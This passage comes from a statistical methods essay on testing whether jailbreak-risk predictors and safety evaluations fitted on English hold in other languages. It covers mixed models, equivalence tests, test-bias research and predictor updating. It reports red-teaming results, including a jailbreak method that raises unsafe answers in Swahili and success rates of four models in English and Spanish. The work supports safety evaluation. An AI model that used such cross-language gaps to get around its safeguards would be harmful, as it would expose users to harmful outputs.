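where τ² is the variance of v and σ² the variance of ε. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the second term but not the first. A model with only a random intercept assumes that τ² is zero, so its intervals keep narrowing as answers accumulate.

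The table shows the consequences for a test of δ₁ = 0 with many prompts, assuming σ² is 0.15 and the effect of language has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts.

| Answers per prompt in each language | True standard deviation of the difference | As estimated without the random slope | False rejections at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 points | 25 points | 9% |
| 20 | 19 points | 12 points | 21% |
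| 100 | 16 points | 6 points | 49% |

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, found the same pattern in simulations with 24 units, which could be prompts or people. One factor differed between units, as role-play does between prompts, and the other varied within each unit, as language does. With only a random intercept, the false-positive rate for the interaction was 17% with 4 observations per condition, 27% with 8 and 40% with 16. With the random slope, it was about 6% in every case. Barr notes that the slope is unnecessary when each unit has one observation per condition. The regression on differences between averages is therefore safe, because the spread of the differences already includes v.

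Omitting the random slope is a common mistake. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope*, examined interactions of this kind in the *European Sociological Review* from 2011 to 2016. About half of the estimates came from models without the necessary slope, and many of those would probably not have been significant with it. In AI safety, Ford et al. and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* both used random intercepts for prompts and raters but no random slopes. Ford et al.'s intervals for differences between languages are therefore probably too narrow.

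The more recent *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the software can't fit the model. Barr warns that an analyst who simplifies a model for that reason must keep the slope that the tested interaction depends on. In his simulations of a three-way interaction, models that included other random slopes but omitted this one had even more false positives than models with no random slopes.

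### The limit set by small rater panels

When each language has its own raters, more prompts can't make up for having few raters. Suppose raters' average scores on the five-point harm scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 because some people are stricter than others. With nine raters per language, the difference between the two panels' averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.24 points, however many prompts each person rates. Even if the answers were equally harmful in both languages, a gap of 0.4 points could easily arise from who happened to be on each panel.

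In a regression with a separate indicator for every rater, the indicators for the Spanish panel add up to the language indicator, so the software can't estimate both and drops one. A mixed model does produce an estimate for language, but only by assuming that the raters' random intercepts average zero in both populations. If Mexican raters are generally stricter than American ones, the language estimate includes that difference. Larger panels reduce chance differences between the panels, but separating a general difference in strictness from a difference in the answers requires raters who score both languages.

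Estimating how much raters vary is also hard with so few of them. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study from ecology, tested mixed models on data from two to eight mountain ranges. When the software estimated a random effect's variance as zero, which can happen by chance with few groups, false positives were too common.

Model judges create a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that collecting more test items doesn't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treated the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of error. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers,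 the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of observations grew.

Differences between panels affect slopes less than levels, but they can still affect slopes because raters may disagree about role-play answers in particular. Each person rates answers both with and without role-play but works in only one language, so Barr's rule calls for a random slope for role-play for each rater, in addition to the random slope for language for each prompt. Nine people per panel may be too few to estimate the rater slopes well, and adding prompts will not remove the uncertainty in the difference between the languages' role-play slopes.

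## What a non-rejection shows, and how much data is needed

In the three-language example, role-play had a slope of 20 points in English and 25 in Portuguese. The 5-point difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Its standard error was about 4.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from −4 to +14 points. Because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, the data fit a true difference of 10 points just as well as they fit equal slopes.

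A p-value can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. A test may fail to reject because the coefficients are close or because there are too few data. Counsell and Cribbie (2015), in *Equivalence tests for comparing correlation and regression coefficients*, note that small samples almost guarantee a non-rejection, while very large ones lead to rejections over trivial differences. A team that treats non-rejection as proof of equality is therefore more likely to conclude that the coefficients are equal if it collects less data. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize large replication projects for counting two non-significant results in a row as a successful replication, which researchers can almost always achieve with small enough samples.

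Treating a non-rejection as evidence that the predictor holds matters most for small language groups, where prompts, native-speaking testers and human labels are scarce. Marx and Dunaiski, for example, had only one Kiswahili tester. A predictor fitted on English is most likely to pass a Chow test in the languages with the least data, because the test has little power to detect a difference there.

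### How large a difference the test can find

The power of a test is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a given difference exists. Suppose the predictor has one feature, standardized to a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4. That is about right for a yes-or-no outcome with a 20% success rate. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is then

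SE = 0.4 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A test at the 5% level rejects 80% of the time when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 allows for estimates that fall short of the true difference by chance.

With 1,000 prompts in the reference group and 100 in the new one, the standard error is 0.042, so the true difference has to be about 12 percentage points to be detected. Splitting the same 1,100 prompts evenly lowers the standard error to 0.024, and a difference of 7 points is enough. Adding English prompts to the first design hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number of them, the difference would still have to be 11 points if the new group had only 100 prompts.

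These differences are per standard deviation of the feature. If half the prompts use role-play, its standard deviation is 0.5, so 12 points per standard deviation correspond to 24 points between prompts with and without role-play. Suppose role-play adds 20 points in English and nothing in the new language. The design with 100 new prompts would miss this difference about one time in three, compared with about one time in 70 for the balanced design.

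Power also depends on how much the feature varies. If prompt length varies half as much in the new group as in the reference group, 100 new prompts provide as much information about its slope as 25 prompts that vary as much as the reference group's, and the test needs a true difference of 23 points. Repeated answers or ratings reduce power further because they lower the effective number of independent observations, which the design effect measures.

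### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin M, the largest slope difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least M in either direction, and the team concludes that the slopes are equivalent only if the data reject it.

Counsell and Cribbie adapted two such tests to regression slopes. The first consists of two one-sided tests. If D is the estimated difference, these use

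t₁ = (D + M)/SE and t₂ = (D − M)/SE

In large samples, the team concludes equivalence at the 5% level if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test has its own 5% error rate, and the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once.

| Prompts in reference and new group | True difference found with 80% power | 90% interval | Chance of showing equivalence within 5 points if the slopes are equal |
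|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100 | 12 points | ±6.9 points | 0% |
| 550 and 550 | 7 points | ±4.0 points | 33% |
| 1,100 and 1,100 | 5 points | ±2.8 points | 80% |

In the first design, the interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a margin of 5 points even if the estimated difference is zero. With 1,000 English prompts, the team needs about 210 prompts from the new group to have any chance of showing equivalence. The team can calculate this minimum before collecting data.

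Counsell and Cribbie recommend their other test, based on a method by Anderson and Hauck, because it has more power. Its p-value is

p = Φ((|D| − M)/SE) − Φ((−|D| − M)/SE)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This test can conclude equivalence in the first design if the estimated difference is below about half a point. That would happen 10% of the time if the slopes were equal and 5% of the time if they really differed by 5 points. A positive result would therefore be only twice as likely under equality as under a difference that the team considers too large, which is weak evidence. The interval rule is safer for small groups.

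### Setting the margin from a decision

A slope error of M shifts the forecast by 2M for a prompt two standard deviations from the average. A team that can accept forecasts up to 10 points off within that range can set a margin of 5 points.

A filter may need a narrower margin. Suppose the predictor forecasts a 20% harm rate for an average prompt and 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation of the feature, and the filter blocks prompts with a forecast above 30%. If the feature is normally distributed, the filter blocks the 16% of prompts more than one standard deviation above average. If the true slope in the new language is 5 points, only prompts more than two standard deviations above average have a harm rate above 30%, so the filter wrongly blocks about 14% of all prompts. If the true slope is 15 points, the filter wrongly lets through about 9% of all prompts.

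If the team can accept wrong decisions on at most 5% of prompts, the slope in the new language has to be between about 8 and 12 points, a margin of 2 points either way. The team would need about 6,900 prompts in each language for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin. Few safety evaluations are that large, so a team may have to refit the predictor for the new language or accept a less certain conclusion.

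The intercept needs its own margin, because a predictor can have equal slopes across groups and still predict the wrong level of harm for some of them. The team should set both margins before looking at the results, since it could otherwise widen them until the intervals fit inside.

### Evidence from employment and college admissions tests

Psychologists have used regressions with group interactions since the 1960s to check whether test scores predict performance equally well for different ethnic groups. They usually found no difference in slopes, and professional guidelines and textbooks came to treat this as settled. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) argued that most of the studies were too small to support that conclusion. Among 86 studies of employment tests published between 1983 and 1994, the median sample was 113 people.

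They simulated about 3.2 million combinations of conditions, with total samples of 100 to 1,000 people. When slopes really differed, the average power was 56%. That average depends on the conditions they chose, which included slope differences that explained as much as 15% of the variance in performance. In conditions typical of general mental ability tests, power averaged 14% when the slope difference explained 1% of the variance and 39% when it explained 4%. Unequal group sizes, measurement error and a restricted range of scores all reduced power. Employers restrict the range when they observe the performance only of people they hired, and a safety team would do the same by analyzing only prompts that had passed a filter.

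Large samples don't always solve the problem. Aguinis and colleagues reexamined a study of 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers that had found no significant slope difference, and calculated that its power to detect the difference it had observed was only 10%. Power calculated this way is at most about 50% whenever the observed difference is not significant, so it adds little to the test result. In a second comparison, with 6,296 African American workers, the observed difference was close to zero and the calculated power was 5%, the same as the false-rejection rate.

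The study could reliably have detected only a large difference between the groups' slopes. The published correlations and standard deviations imply slopes of 0.158 for White workers and 0.123 for the other group, with a standard error of 0.036 for the difference. Almost all of that standard error comes from the smaller group. The true difference would have to be about 0.10, nearly two-thirds of the White workers' slope, for the study to have 80% power. The concern about power was justified, although the 10% figure is a poor argument for it.

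The simulations also produced false differences in intercepts when the test scores contained measurement error and one group scored higher on average. With a reliability of 0.80 and a gap of one standard deviation between the groups, the test for equal intercepts falsely rejected 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500. A noisy toxicity score could cause the same error in a test of a jailbreak predictor if one language's prompts score higher on average.

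The replies used much more data. *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (Mattern and Patterson, 2013) analyzed over 475,000 US students and found that slope differences explained only another 0.1% to 1.3% of the variance in first-year grades. College grades were lower than predicted for Black and Hispanic students and higher than predicted for women. *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) examined job performance without using the faulty intercept test and still found that ability tests typically overpredicted African Americans' performance, whether or not the slopes differed.

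The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small difference. The range that Mattern and Patterson call minimal includes 1% of the variance, which Aguinis and colleagues consider enough to cause many wrong hiring decisions. An agreed margin would have made this dispute easier to resolve.

An average across colleges may not describe individual colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, reanalyzed Mattern and Patterson's data with a model that let the coefficients vary between hundreds of yearly cohorts at 176 colleges. Average slope differences between ethnic groups were small, but their size and direction varied between cohorts by more than sampling error could explain. Before corrections, predicted grades for equally qualified students from different groups differed by up to 0.25 on a four-point scale in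 many cohorts. Dahlke and Sackett (2021), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, concluded instead that the familiar patterns do generalize. They argued for analyzing the predictors as one combined score, as colleges that weigh them together would use them. The College Board, which runs the SAT, funded their study.

Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, also used a combined score. They compared regressions by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients. The regression with separate slopes and intercepts scored best in all 247 cohorts with Black and White students and all 264 with Hispanic and White students. This is hard to reconcile with the low power the same researchers had emphasized. The cohorts averaged only 120 Black students, so even if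 the slopes differed in every cohort, the simpler regression should have scored better in some by chance. The criterion also doesn't measure whether a difference is large enough to matter.

### Many languages at once

Suppose a team has 1,000 English prompts and 100 in each of ten other languages, and tests each language's slope against the English slope at the 5% level. If all the slopes are equal, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so the team rejects only when p is below 0.5%. This limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%, but the true difference needed for 80% power rises from 12 points to 15. A non-rejection after the correction is therefore even weaker evidence of equal slopes.

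Equivalence tests don't need this correction if the team claims that all ten languages are equivalent to English and makes the claim only when every language passes. But if each language has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass would be only 11% with independent tests. In practice it would be somewhat higher because the tests share the English data.

One joint test of all ten differences avoids the problem of multiple tests. Its power depends on how the differences are distributed among the languages:

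| True slopes compared with English | Power of the joint test | Power to detect a given differing language after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| One language differs by 12 points | 47% | 52% |
| Five are 6 points higher, five are 6 points lower | 93% | 8% |

The joint test is good at finding many moderate differences, but nine languages that match English can hide one that doesn't.

Medical researchers use joint tests to check whether a treatment works equally well in different kinds of patients. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* that the usual chi-square approximation for these tests can be poor for yes-or-no outcomes, even with a moderate number of interactions. One remedy is a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst fits the regression without interactions, simulates many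 datasets from it and computes the likelihood-ratio statistic for each. This shows how large the statistic tends to be when the null hypothesis is true. Another method treats the interactions as random effects and tests whether their variance is zero.

A hierarchical model uses the same idea for estimation. It assumes that the languages' true slopes vary around an average with standard deviation τ, and it pulls each language's own estimate toward that average:

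adjusted slope = average + w × (own estimate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the language's own slope. Suppose τ is 3 points and a language's own slope estimate is 12 points below average. With 100 prompts, s is 4 points and w is 0.36, so the adjusted slope is 4.3 points below average. With 1,000 prompts, w is 0.85 and the adjusted slope is 10.2 points below average.

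This adjustment makes the estimates more accurate overall, because extreme results in small samples are often due to chance. But if the language with the small sample really is unusual, the adjustment removes most of that difference from its estimate. The estimate of τ may also come mainly from well-tested languages, which may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

Hierarchical models can also make equivalence too easy to show. For a language with 100 prompts, the 90% interval around the adjusted slope is ±3.9 points, compared with ±6.6 points from the language's own data. A language with an adjusted slope near the average would therefore pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, which it could never pass on its own data. Even a language with no prompts would pass, because the model's 90% interval for its slope is the average ±4.9 points. A team that uses such a model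 should report each language's own estimate and interval next to the adjusted ones, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from other languages.

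## Diagnosing a rejection and deciding where an evaluation applies

When a Chow test rejects, at least one coefficient differs between the groups. The team's next step depends on how it differs. Suppose a predictor has one feature, x, and the log-odds of a harmful answer in the reference group are −2 + x. A new group can differ in level, strength or direction:

| Group | Log-odds of harm | Harm rate at x = 2 | Ranking of prompts by risk |
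|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2 + x | 50% | Risk rises with x |
| Different level | −1 + x | 73% | Same |
| Different strength | −2 + 0.5x | 27% | Same |
| Different direction | −2 − 0.5x | 5% | Reversed |

A difference in level multiplies every prompt's odds of harm by the same number, here about 2.7. With the difference in strength, the old forecasts are right at x = 0 but too high for prompts with a larger x. How a difference between groups divides into level and strength depends on where the team sets zero. If the team moved zero to the current x = 2, the group with the weaker slope would also have a lower intercept.

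With several features, a difference in level never changes the ranking, but a difference in strength can change it unless every slope changes by the same positive factor. Suppose the log-odds are −2 + x₁ + x₂. A prompt with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 has a 50% harm rate, and one with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.5 has a 38% rate. If the slope of x₁ halves in the new group, the first rate falls to 27% and the second stays at 38%, so the order reverses even though no slope changed sign.

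In jailbreak data, the direction of an effect can differ between groups. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports how often models gave unsafe answers to requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of plain requests in both English and Swahili. One jailbreak method lowered the rate to 0% in English and raised it to 47.5% in Swahili. A predictor fitted on the English results would give that method a negative slope, so it would rank the most successful Swahili prompts last. With GPT-4o, the same method multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 4 in English and 14 in German, which is a difference in strength.

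### Rejections caused by the wrong curve

A Chow test can also reject because the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose the harm rate is x² in both groups, but x is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in one group's prompts and from 0.5 to 1 in the other's. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. With yes-or-no outcomes, a test for equal slopes rejects 80% of the time at about 90 prompts per group.

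Harm depends on x in the same way in both groups, so it would be wrong to interpret this rejection as a difference in that relationship. The rejection is still a correct warning about the fitted line, because the first group's line predicts a 46% harm rate at x = 1, where the true rate is 100%.

The team should first check whether the groups' feature values overlap, for example by plotting each feature's distribution in both groups. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that the relationship between features and outcome can only be compared at feature values that occur in both groups. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of a change in that relationship is ill-defined and impossible to estimate when the groups share no values.

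The next check is to add flexible terms, such as squares of the features, and repeat the test. In the example, the same regression with x² fits both groups, and the differences between their coefficients disappear. But the second group has no prompts with x below 0.5, so any estimate of its harm rate there is still a guess.

If the groups overlap partly, reweighting can help. Suppose the first group's prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and the second's from 0.25 to 1. A straight line fitted to each group has a slope of 0.75 in the first and 1.25 in the second, but among prompts between 0.25 and 0.75 the slope is 1.0 in both. When prompts are spread less evenly, the team can fit a second regression that uses the features to predict which group a prompt came from, then weight each prompt by its estimated probability of belonging to the other group. Kinds of prompt that only one group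 writes get almost no weight, and the weighted groups have about the same mix of features. A straight line may still fit badly, but it now fits equally badly in both groups.

Reweighting limits the result to the kinds of prompt the groups share. It also makes the estimates less precise, because a few prompts can receive much of the total weight.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* uses the same idea to split a predictor's loss of accuracy into the part caused by a changed mix of features and the part caused by a changed relationship between features and outcome. If most of the loss comes from the mix, the team probably needs a better curve, or more reference prompts of the kinds common in the new group. If most of it comes from the relationship, the predictor needs different coefficients for the new group.

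### Checking the old predictor on new data

Before changing the predictor, the team should measure how well it works in the new group. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical research, repeats earlier advice not to update a model until researchers have done this. The team applies the predictor unchanged to a sample of the new group's prompts and compares its forecasts with the observed outcomes. The team should check the harm labels first, because otherwise it may adjust the predictor to fit the judge's mistakes.

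Three numbers describe most of the ways a predictor can fail. The average forecast should match the observed harm rate. The calibration slope, from regressing the outcomes on the predictor's log-odds, should be 1. The c-statistic measures ranking, and guessing gives 0.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with a harmful answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen prompt with a harmless one.

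The next table shows the reference predictor applied to the four groups above, assuming that x takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. The average forecast is therefore always 50%.

| Group | Observed harm rate | Calibration slope | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 1 | 0.82 |
| Different level | 67% | 1 | 0.81 |
| Different strength | 29% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Different direction | 6% | −0.5 | 0.32 |

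The c-statistic falls to 0.69 in the group with the weaker slope, even though the predictor still ranks that group's prompts correctly. The feature x is less informative there, and no other ranking by x would do better. A c-statistic below 0.5 is more alarming because reversing the ranking would improve it.

When a predictor uses several features, its calibration slope can be 1 even if the features' effects have changed in ways that cancel out, such as a stronger effect of role-play and a weaker effect of length. Comparing average forecasts with observed rates within each attack category and topic helps find such changes.

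Zhang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their model of safety in ten languages. Its area under the curve, which equals the c-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.940 and fell to 0.875 when they held out a whole language. That result is encouraging for ranking, but their dataset has the same prompts in every language, so the model could learn how hard each prompt was from the other nine languages. Ranking new prompts in a new language is harder, and a high c-statistic doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall.

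### Choosing how much to change

The remedy depends on the kind of difference. If the groups differ in level, the team adjusts the intercept. If all the slopes are weaker or stronger by the same factor, the team can rescale them together. If the slopes have changed by different factors or in direction, the team has to refit them.

Refitting everything might seem the safest choice, but it discards what the reference data show about the features. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a way to decide how far to go when updating a clinical prediction model. For a predictor with p slopes, the procedure uses up to three likelihood-ratio tests, all at the same significance level:

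1. Compare a full refit with the original predictor, using p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has only a new intercept, using p degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a version that has a new intercept and one common factor for all the slopes, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, use the rescaled version. If it is, use the refit.

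Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to three medical predictors:

| Predicted outcome | New patients | Outcome rate, original and new | Calibration slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent (low-risk) prostate cancer | 278 | 20%, 49% | 1.01 | New intercept |
| Death within six months of a brain injury | 822 | 24%, 34% | 1.25 | Full refit |
| Serious bacterial infection in children with fever | 2,019 | 13%, 11% | 0.96 | Full refit |

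The prostate predictor's intercept had to increase by 2.58, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 13. A full refit was significantly better than the original predictor, so a team that ran only that comparison would have chosen the refit. But the refit was not significantly better than updating the intercept alone (p = 0.40), and it overfitted. Its calibration slope after correction for optimism was 0.86, so its predictions were too extreme.

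The brain-injury predictor had nearly the right intercept, although deaths were 10 percentage points more common among the new patients, because their measured characteristics accounted for the higher death rate. The strength of its individual predictors had changed, by different factors. Comparing death rates alone would have suggested the wrong remedy.

In simulations where the original predictor was correct, the procedure updated it unnecessarily 5% to 8% of the time, most often in small samples. It also gave more accurate coefficients than always refitting. With five events per coefficient, the mean squared error in the prostate example was 1.0 for the procedure and 8.0 for a refit.

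*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* adapts the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories. With five harm ratings and three features, its first test would have 16 degrees of freedom. However, it ignores the order of the ratings because it uses a regression for unordered categories. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a compromise between rescaling and refitting, which is to change the predictor through the smallest set of features that recovers the lost performance. This would suit a case like the Swahili one, where a single attack category may account for most of the problem.

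The procedure keeps the old predictor by default, which is a serious drawback for safety work. In the fever example, the full sample indicated that a refit was needed, but the procedure kept the original predictor in 65% of simulations with small samples. Keeping it can be reasonable for forecasting, because coefficients fitted on a few prompts may be worse than slightly wrong ones from a large dataset. But a decision to keep the predictor is not evidence that it holds in the new group. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

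The procedure also treats the original coefficients as exact. Vergouwe and colleagues recommend it mainly when the original data are unavailable. A safety team usually has its own reference data, so it can use the regression with interactions to account for the uncertainty in both groups.

Sometimes updating the predictor isn't enough. The old coefficients are a poor starting point if the new group's prompts barely overlap with the reference group's, if the features don't mean the same thing in both groups, or if attackers in the new group use techniques that the features don't describe. In these cases, the team has to evaluate the new group separately, using that group's own prompts and harm labels, and base any safety claim about it on those results.

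### Cleary's definition of test bias

Educational researchers have argued since the 1960s about what follows when a regression differs between groups. Cleary (1968, *Test Bias*) called a test biased against or in favor of a subgroup if predictions from the common regression line are consistently too low or too high for its members. Cleary (1966, *Test Bias*) compared how well SAT scores predicted the college grades of Black and White students at three colleges. The regression lines differed significantly at only one college, where the predictions for Black students were too high. Temp (1971, *Test Bias*) extended the comparison to 13 institutions.

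By this definition, a jailbreak predictor is biased if its forecasts for Hindi prompts are consistently too low. These forecasts leave Hindi users exposed to harm that the team did not expect. If the forecasts are too high instead, they lead a filter to block too many of these users' harmless requests.

Cleary's definition of an unbiased predictor is looser than the Chow test's null hypothesis. In the first section's example, the predictor from group A is off by 20 points for every prompt in group B, too high for half of them and too low for the other half. Read literally, the definition would not count this as bias against B, because the predictions are not consistently too high or too low.

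Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) describe the objections in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, argued that the definition assumes the outcome itself is measured without bias. For a jailbreak predictor, this means assuming that the judge is equally accurate in both languages. Thorndike also thought that fairness is a property of how a test is used, not of the test itself, so groups need not share a regression line. An organization can use different lines and thresholds for different groups.

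Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that a selection rule is fair if it selects the same share of the people who would succeed in each group. This definition can contradict Cleary's. *Predictive validities* (2009) objects that the SAT looks biased in favor of minorities under Cleary's definition but biased against them under Cole's.

The same conflict arises with filters. Groups A and D in the first section had identical coefficients, with a 10% success rate without role-play and 30% with it, but role-play made up half of A's prompts and 90% of D's. A filter that blocks every role-play prompt would stop 75% of the successful attacks in A and 96% in D. It would also block 44% of the prompts in A that would have drawn harmless answers, and 88% of those in D. The predictor is unbiased by Cleary's definition, and there is no difference in coefficients for a Chow test to detect, yet the filter treats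 the groups very differently. Equal coefficients support a claim about forecasts, but error rates in each group are needed to show that a filter works equally well for everyone.

### Stable coefficients as evidence about causes

If a coefficient stays the same in very different groups, that may suggest the feature causes harm. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this intuition into a method. It assumes that an outcome's relationship with its direct causes stays the same when other things change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. A regression that omits some of the causes, or uses features that are only correlated with them, can change from one setting to another.

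The method tests, for every possible set of features, whether a regression on that set has the same coefficients and error variance in every setting. One version uses Chow's predictive test. The researcher then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose the settings are languages and the features are role-play and prompt length. The four possible sets are neither feature, role-play alone, length alone, and both. If only the two sets with role-play pass, the method identifies role-play as a cause. When its assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance that it wrongly identifies any feature as a cause is at most 5%.

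Peters and colleagues tried the method on yeast, using experiments that each deleted one gene. It identified eight pairs in which one gene seemed to affect the other and a deletion experiment was available to check the effect. Six of the eight (75%) were correct by their criterion, compared with 9.2% of random guesses.

Low power affects this method differently from an ordinary Chow test. With little data, many sets of features pass, few features appear in all of them, and the method usually identifies no causes. With data from a single setting, it can never identify any. A single regression that passes a Chow test is therefore weak evidence about causes, and a feature has stronger support as a cause when every regression without it fails.

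The main obstacle for jailbreak research is the assumption that changing the setting doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome. A different language can change how a model responds to the same request, for example because the developer did less safety training in that language. Then even the true causes may have different coefficients, and possibly no set of features will pass the test. Peters and colleagues suggest a version that allows the mechanism to change in a few settings, but the researcher has to assume a limit on how many. Unmeasured causes of both the features and the outcome are another problem, and handling them requires a different test that is much harder to compute.

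A team can study most features of a prompt more directly by varying them. For example, it can write each request with and without role-play and compare the results, which researchers studying past exam results or careers can't do.

### When a clear difference is small

With 20,000 prompts in each language, harm rates of 10% in English and 11% in Portuguese differ by more than three standard errors (p ≈ 0.001). Whether this difference should restrict a safety claim based on English data is debatable.

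One reason not to restrict a claim after a rejection is that no two populations are exactly alike. If every detectable difference limited a claim, the teams that tested most thoroughly would have the narrowest claims. A statistically significant difference may also have little practical importance. In the fever example, the tests clearly favored a refit, but refitting raised the c-statistic only from 0.76 to 0.77.

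However, a difference of one percentage point in jailbreak success means 10,000 more harmful answers per million adversarial prompts. The difference may also be concentrated in a few prompts. An average gap of 1 point could come from a 20-point gap on 5% of the prompts, perhaps all on a single dangerous topic.

Attackers make this worse because once they find the weak topic or language, they can use it every time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, argues for broader language coverage in jailbreak tests because an attacker can use a language that has few ordinary users.

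Whether a difference between groups should restrict a claim depends on what is being claimed. If the claim is about average harm in ordinary use, a clear difference that lies within a margin chosen in advance should not restrict it, though the team should report the size of the difference. If the claim is that determined attackers will rarely succeed, the team needs to look for groups of prompts with gaps much larger than the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for this kind of search. Experts must decide beforehand how large a subgroup and how large a change must be to matter, so the analyst cannot set those limits after seeing the results.

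### What developers and institutes report

Most published results broken down by language are rates. In the joint test by AI safety institutes, Vij and colleagues reported the share of acceptable answers, the share of refusals and the rate of disagreement between the judge and human annotators. The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other.

Vij and colleagues also divided the results by harm category, which gives some information about relationships. Safeguards against jailbreaks were weaker in other languages than in English, but safeguards for privacy were weaker in English. For one model, the share of acceptable answers on privacy was about 14% lower in English than in the best other language. So the direction of the gap between English and other languages depends on the harm category. In a regression, this would appear as an interaction between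 language and harm category, and a single rate per language would hide it. They don't test whether these differences exceed chance, and the figures for each language come from a single run.

Developers may report only one score per language for each model. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*, for example, lists scores by language for several models, ranging from 87.0% to 98.5% for Yoruba. These scores measure capability rather than safety, and they can't show whether particular kinds of prompt cause more trouble in one language than in another.

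The Frontier Model Forum goes further in its brief, advising developers to report safety results separately by language, dialect or script, harm category, attack method and disagreement between raters, rather than combine them into one score. It also suggests testing combinations of language, cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise. Such data would be enough to estimate many interactions, but the brief doesn't recommend estimating them or testing whether an attack method's effect differs between languages.

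Some academic studies do report relationships. Ford and colleagues included interactions between language and attack technique in their regression. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a language's overall difficulty resembles a difference in level, and the gaps for individual prompts resemble interactions. The model doesn't allow for a difference in strength, because it treats each prompt as separating safer from less safe models equally sharply in every language.

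Institutes and developers could let other researchers run such analyses by publishing the number of prompts and harmful answers for each combination of language, harm category and attack method. These counts are enough to fit a logistic regression with interactions. Results for individual prompts would be better, because a test has to account for prompts used in more than one language. A developer could release these results under code numbers and keep the prompts private.

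## What comparisons across languages and dialects have found

Most published comparisons give a success rate for each language. Ford and colleagues at the data-annotation company Appen also estimated how the effects of attack techniques differ between two languages. Native speakers translated 363 English prompts written by experienced red teamers into Mexican Spanish. Each prompt had a text-only version and a version with an image, and the researchers sent both versions to four models in both languages. Nine American annotators rated the English answers and nine Mexican annotators rated the Spanish ones, producing 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 on the five-point scale counted as a successful attack.

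### Four models in English and Spanish

| Model | English success rate | Spanish success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | −18.5 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | +4.4 |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% | −5.2 |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. In the regression, Pixtral's odds of giving a harmful answer were 3.7 times Qwen's in English and 0.78 times Qwen's in Spanish. Applying a single correction for Spanish to all the English rates would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

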